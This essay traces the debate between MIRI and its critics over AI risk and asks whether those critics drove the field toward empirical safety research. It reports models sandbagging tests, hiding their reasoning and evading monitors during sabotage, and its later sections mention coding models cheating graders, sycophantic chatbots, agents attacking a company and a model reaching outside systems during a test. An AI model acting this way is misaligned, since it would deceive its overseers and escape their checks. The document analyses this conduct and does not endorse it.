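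Developers can also monitor the model after release, when the situations are real. OpenAI now does this whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for a customer. Part of this monitoring is reading the model's written reasoning, and the trend there is unfavourable. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage. Because it was following instructions, these results show an ability and not an inclination. Still, a model that can hide its reasoning when asked could also do so for reasons of its own, and its developers would find that harder to detect.

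### A series of growing accidents

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he would be far more optimistic about civilisation handling the danger well if he expected a superintelligence to be preceded by a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last, that people could "plot on neat charts". He instead thought the problems that matter would appear only after a self-improving AI had taken off, too late for anyone to learn from them.

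Visible accidents by the end of 2026 included flattering chatbots that misled their users, coding models that cheated on their tasks, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents that attacked another company. These were more serious than the accidents of a few years earlier, and developers responded to them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The company was strengthening its safeguards after an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

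So Yudkowsky's condition is partly met, though he had predicted that it would not be. But there is no agreed scale for the severity of these accidents, and there are too few cases to form a neat chart. His hope also depended on how people would react. About two weeks after news of the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model and its first to reach the level of hacking ability that it classifies as critical. The company had added better isolation, monitoring and tests before the release. Whether it handled the problem well depends on whether safeguards improve faster than models, which a few months of evidence cannot settle.

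### Does the case for doom make testable predictions?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that no experiment could test Yudkowsky's case. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares restate the context-change argument as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. On this argument, methods that people could test only on weak systems have to work on the first real attempt.

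Barnett and colleagues complain that if this theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, nobody can check it. When current models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the models learned to imitate friendly people, so their behaviour reveals little about their real motives. One could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office and might secretly be planning to poison everyone, but Barnett and colleagues see no reason to believe in such a plot without specific evidence. When current models behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as evidence of alien drives, although people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

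They also doubt that there is a sharp gap between AIs that are easy to switch off and AIs that could take over the world. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and correct them. They credit the ordinary process of releasing models and fixing their problems with making language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

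In the comments, one defender of Yudkowsky replied that some arguments about the future have to be logical. There may be good reasons to expect a behaviour only in very capable systems, and pointing out that it has not happened yet does not answer them. The same reader complained that sceptics dismiss such behaviour as contrived when researchers produce it in a laboratory. Another reader noted that an AI's goals need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

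The defenders are right that a theory can be true even if its most important prediction can't be tested until it is too late. But such a theory deserves much less confidence than Yudkowsky and Soares express, unless its other predictions do well. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for Yudkowsky's views, because people could check some of their consequences. He expected reality to correct an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values, and models that understand an instruction and break it anyway fit this quite well. He did not expect a visible series of accidents, and was wrong. Neither result tests what happens across the gap.

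Experiments on very weak systems have revealed at least one important fault long in advance. A commenter on the same essay described a 1998 study in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. The researchers rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 was cheating its graders in a much more sophisticated way. The bicycle study showed the kind of failure to expect, but not how to prevent it in a system as capable as o3.

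Both sides could make their claims easier to test. Before training a more capable model, a developer could commit to a fixed set of safety methods and ask people on each side to predict how often the model will misbehave in tests and in monitored use. If the predictions based on weaker models stay accurate through several large increases in ability, Barnett and colleagues will have good evidence that the middle range exists and that people can learn from it. If the prediction errors grow with each increase, or if behaviour in use becomes steadily worse than in tests, developers will have measured context change directly while they can still respond to it.

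## Did the critics cause the turn to empirical work?

The leading laboratories now look for safety problems by training, testing and examining their own models, much as Goertzel and Steinhardt recommended. Both men forecast this change well, but that does not show that the critics caused it. The critics caused it only if it would have come later, or taken a different form, without them.

### A plan from 2013

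At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt urged MIRI to recruit machine learning academics. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before outsiders could work on it. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Amodei thought it would be enough to explain in plain English what the problems were and why they mattered, and academics would do the rest. MIRI (2014) also recorded that Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

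Three months later, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said he would make the case to other researchers by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems do and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) did almost exactly this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They blamed accidents on poor design, gave the growing autonomy of AI systems as a reason to study accidents, wrote in ordinary English, and suggested experiments. Steinhardt and Christiano were coauthors, and the paper credits their earlier informal writing as an inspiration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the paper's list of problems "a commonly cited taxonomy for AI safety".

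The critics said what they wanted to do, did it, and found a large audience, which is good evidence that they influenced the turn to empirical work. It is not conclusive, because researchers who cite a list of problems might have studied those problems anyway.

### Where the critics went

Amodei worked at Google when he wrote *Concrete Problems*. By June 2017, when the paper on learning from human preferences appeared, he and Christiano were both at OpenAI. Their co-author Legg was at DeepMind, which he had co-founded. They kept working on the method. A group that included Legg and Amodei wrote a 2018 paper on Atari games, and one that included Amodei and Christiano wrote a 2020 paper on writing summaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both. Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs.

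Christiano was less of an outsider than the others. At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky asked what "Paul" was doing, and Muehlhauser said Paul was developing the work on probability and logic from a November 2012 MIRI workshop.

Karnofsky became a funder as head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and later moved to Anthropic. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes his job there as designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models.

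Several of the critics later held positions where they could decide what large organisations studied or funded. It is harder to know what those organisations would have done with other people in charge.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) describes how he went from sceptic to advocate on the risks of advanced AI. A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details.

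In 2012 Holden Karnofsky noticed that almost no experts in AI endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state, and he thought his own distinction between tools and agents might be one. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He learned that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

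Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more. He had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico that persuaded him that the experts had no hidden counterarguments.

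He also retreated from two of his 2012 objections. He still saw some promise in tools, but deep learning had made it look very hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and reinforcement learning had made agents look easier to build than tools. After reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he was also less convinced that plans without feedback loops nearly always fail, though he still thought feedback loops were very valuable.

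Karnofsky had therefore come to agree with MIRI about the problem. He had not come to agree that its mathematics was the solution.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's recent theoretical work before deciding how much to give it. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Chris Olah were technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven professors and a graduate student were external reviewers. The fifth result, on logical induction, was not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

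The reviewers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transformed society within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress.

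All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, published that June, so they were judging MIRI's approach just after proposing a different one. This doesn't make them wrong, but they were not independent of one another or of Karnofsky, who had shared his complaints about MIRI with Amodei and Steinhardt since at least 2013. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

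Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, partly because it thought it might have misjudged the research and partly to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem. It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received so far.

### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", an attempt to describe completely, from first principles, how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Dewey accepted that a serious design mistake in a powerful AI could be catastrophic, and that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory. He thought the research had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people who were building advanced AI, if it reached maturity and little other safety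 work existed.

He gave two main reasons for such a low figure. First, he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to fix or prevent a fault in a real AI system. Second, few AI researchers supported the work, and those who didn't included some he considered thoughtful about the risks.

Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent because other safety research might also make the theory unnecessary. He had most hope for training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such an AI could have an imperfect understanding of human values, as long as it understood people well enough to ask before doing anything drastic. People could then correct its other mistakes. Dewey also thought that if the lack of a theory was dangerous, some of the resulting failures would probably show up in earlier, weaker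 systems, though he accepted that others might not.

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied that small early decisions can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought a basic theory of reasoning could help AI designers as probability theory already had. The hope is reasonable, but probability theory had proved useful in real systems, and Dewey had complained that MIRI's theories had not.

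Dewey still wanted someone to continue the research, because he thought a 10 per cent chance of a large benefit was worth paying for and few others would fund it.

### The later grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the review made it seem more plausible to Open Philanthropy that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 in February 2019.

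These three grants come to about $6.9 million. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave far more, $30 million, to OpenAI, a laboratory that trained large models. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* episode discusses that grant. Even so, Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI probably kept its research larger than it would otherwise have been.

Open Philanthropy also had a small part in *Concrete Problems*. Christiano worked on the paper with a grant from a 2015 Future of Life Institute programme. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the programme could fund every proposal its panel had judged among the strongest. Christiano might have received his grant without that money.

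### Deep learning as the simpler explanation

In 2005 or 2010, people who wanted to experiment on a dangerous general-purpose AI had no suitable system. Deep learning gave them systems that could play video games, control simulated robots and eventually hold conversations, and these systems misbehaved in ways that anyone could study. Deep learning also made proof less attractive. Amodei and colleagues praised a successful effort to formally verify the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that this is often not feasible for modern machine learning. On this explanation, researchers would have turned to experiments even without the critics.

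The history of learning from human feedback supports it. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite experiments from as early as 2009 on training machines with human feedback, and write that they followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with small problems and with simulated movements that had four degrees of freedom, whereas the robots in the 2017 paper had dozens. Christiano and colleagues say their main contribution was scaling the method up to deep learning, which nobody could have done much earlier.

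Companies also had commercial reasons to continue. A business that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and not insult customers, whatever its managers think about superintelligence.

Even MIRI responded to deep learning. In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, it announced a second research agenda, this one on machine learning. Amodei had moved from biophysics to machine learning, and by the end of 2015 he was first author on a paper about speech recognition.

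However, deep learning does not explain why researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind chose this method in 2017. Christiano and colleagues said one reason was their concern about AIs with the wrong objectives, and they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Without that concern, someone would probably have combined human feedback with deep learning anyway, perhaps some years later and mainly to improve a product.

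### What could tell the explanations apart

*Concrete Problems* found a sizeable body of earlier research on safe exploration and on systems that meet unfamiliar conditions, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. The critics can't have started that earlier research, but they may well have helped to start the work on side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues offered another reason for the gap, though: an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, researchers would have begun to study reward hacking when their agents became good at it.

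Historians could compare laboratories that had equally capable models but different contact with the critics. If laboratories without that contact began empirical work as soon as their models misbehaved, deep learning is the better explanation. If they ignored the misbehavior until they read the critics' papers or hired the critics' colleagues, the critics mattered more. Laboratories read one another's work, so the comparison would be most reliable for the years before *Concrete Problems* became well known.

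The 2015 grant programme offers another test. Researchers who narrowly won a grant were probably much like those who narrowly missed one. If the winners did far more safety research than the others over the next ten years, the money changed what people worked on. But GiveWell could not publish the rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

Until someone does such work, the most likely answer is that deep learning made the turn to experiments nearly inevitable, and the critics sped it up and brought their concern about much more powerful AI into it.

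### Hanson and Goertzel

Good arguments were not enough to give Hanson and Goertzel as much influence as Amodei. Neither of them ran a leading laboratory or a large fund, and there is little sign that the people who did followed their advice.

In 2022 Hanson argued again for waiting. He thought that even if powerful AI might arrive within a few decades, working on the problem now made sense only if there was something useful to do, and if doing it was better than investing the money and spending it once the problems were concrete. This was his old argument, but it no longer depended on AI being a century away. It is much weaker in 2026, because researchers now have systems with concrete faults.

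Hanson also told a *LessWrong* reader that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against people. The reader pointed out that European powers had fought one another constantly and still managed to divide up Africa. To a similar comparison with humans and horses, Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out as servants in a society of horses. This is a real difference, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that AIs that begin in their developer's service can still cooperate against its wishes.

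Goertzel has also kept his position. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that his conclusion was largely the same as in his 2010 essay. He still objected to treating a catastrophe as almost certain because it could not be ruled out. He did not expect larger language models to become AGI, but expected some combination of technologies to produce it by about 2029. He recommended that many people build and govern it openly, and worried that fear would lead to control by a small elite.

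His new evidence was that training can shape how language models behave. This suggested to him that machines can learn values, which is a fair conclusion. He also took it to show that intelligence and good values tend to go together, and added that mammals are both cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles. This second conclusion does not follow, because training can also give a capable model bad values, as it did when researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. One of his readers noted that Yudkowsky and Soares do not call beneficial AGI impossible. Their claim is about a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

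### What the critics owed to the institute

The Singularity Institute introduced several of its critics, including Legg, to AGI or its dangers. Karnofsky learned about the risks in 2007 from people around the institute. Some of those people later helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Amodei and Steinhardt belonged to it by 2013. Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company in 2000 to ask its staff to slow down and think about safety, and Goertzel was later the institute's head of research for a time.

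In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention, and with inspiring or helping other researchers who were doing useful work. MIRI's people also contributed directly to the turn to experiments. Amodei and colleagues thanked two of them, Jessica Taylor and Marcello Herreshoff (Yudkowsky's co-author on tiling agents), for helpful discussions about *Concrete Problems*.

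The influence went the other way too. When Soares took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum as So8res. He wrote that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes", referred readers to Karnofsky's 2012 critique, and said he planned to engage more with academics. Karnofsky cited MIRI's improved management as one reason he changed his mind.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. MIRI may therefore have delayed academic research on safety even as it recruited the people who later made the subject respectable. Yudkowsky had been recruiting for a different purpose. He told the 2013 meeting that he was gathering people mainly to do research, rather than to influence someone else's project.
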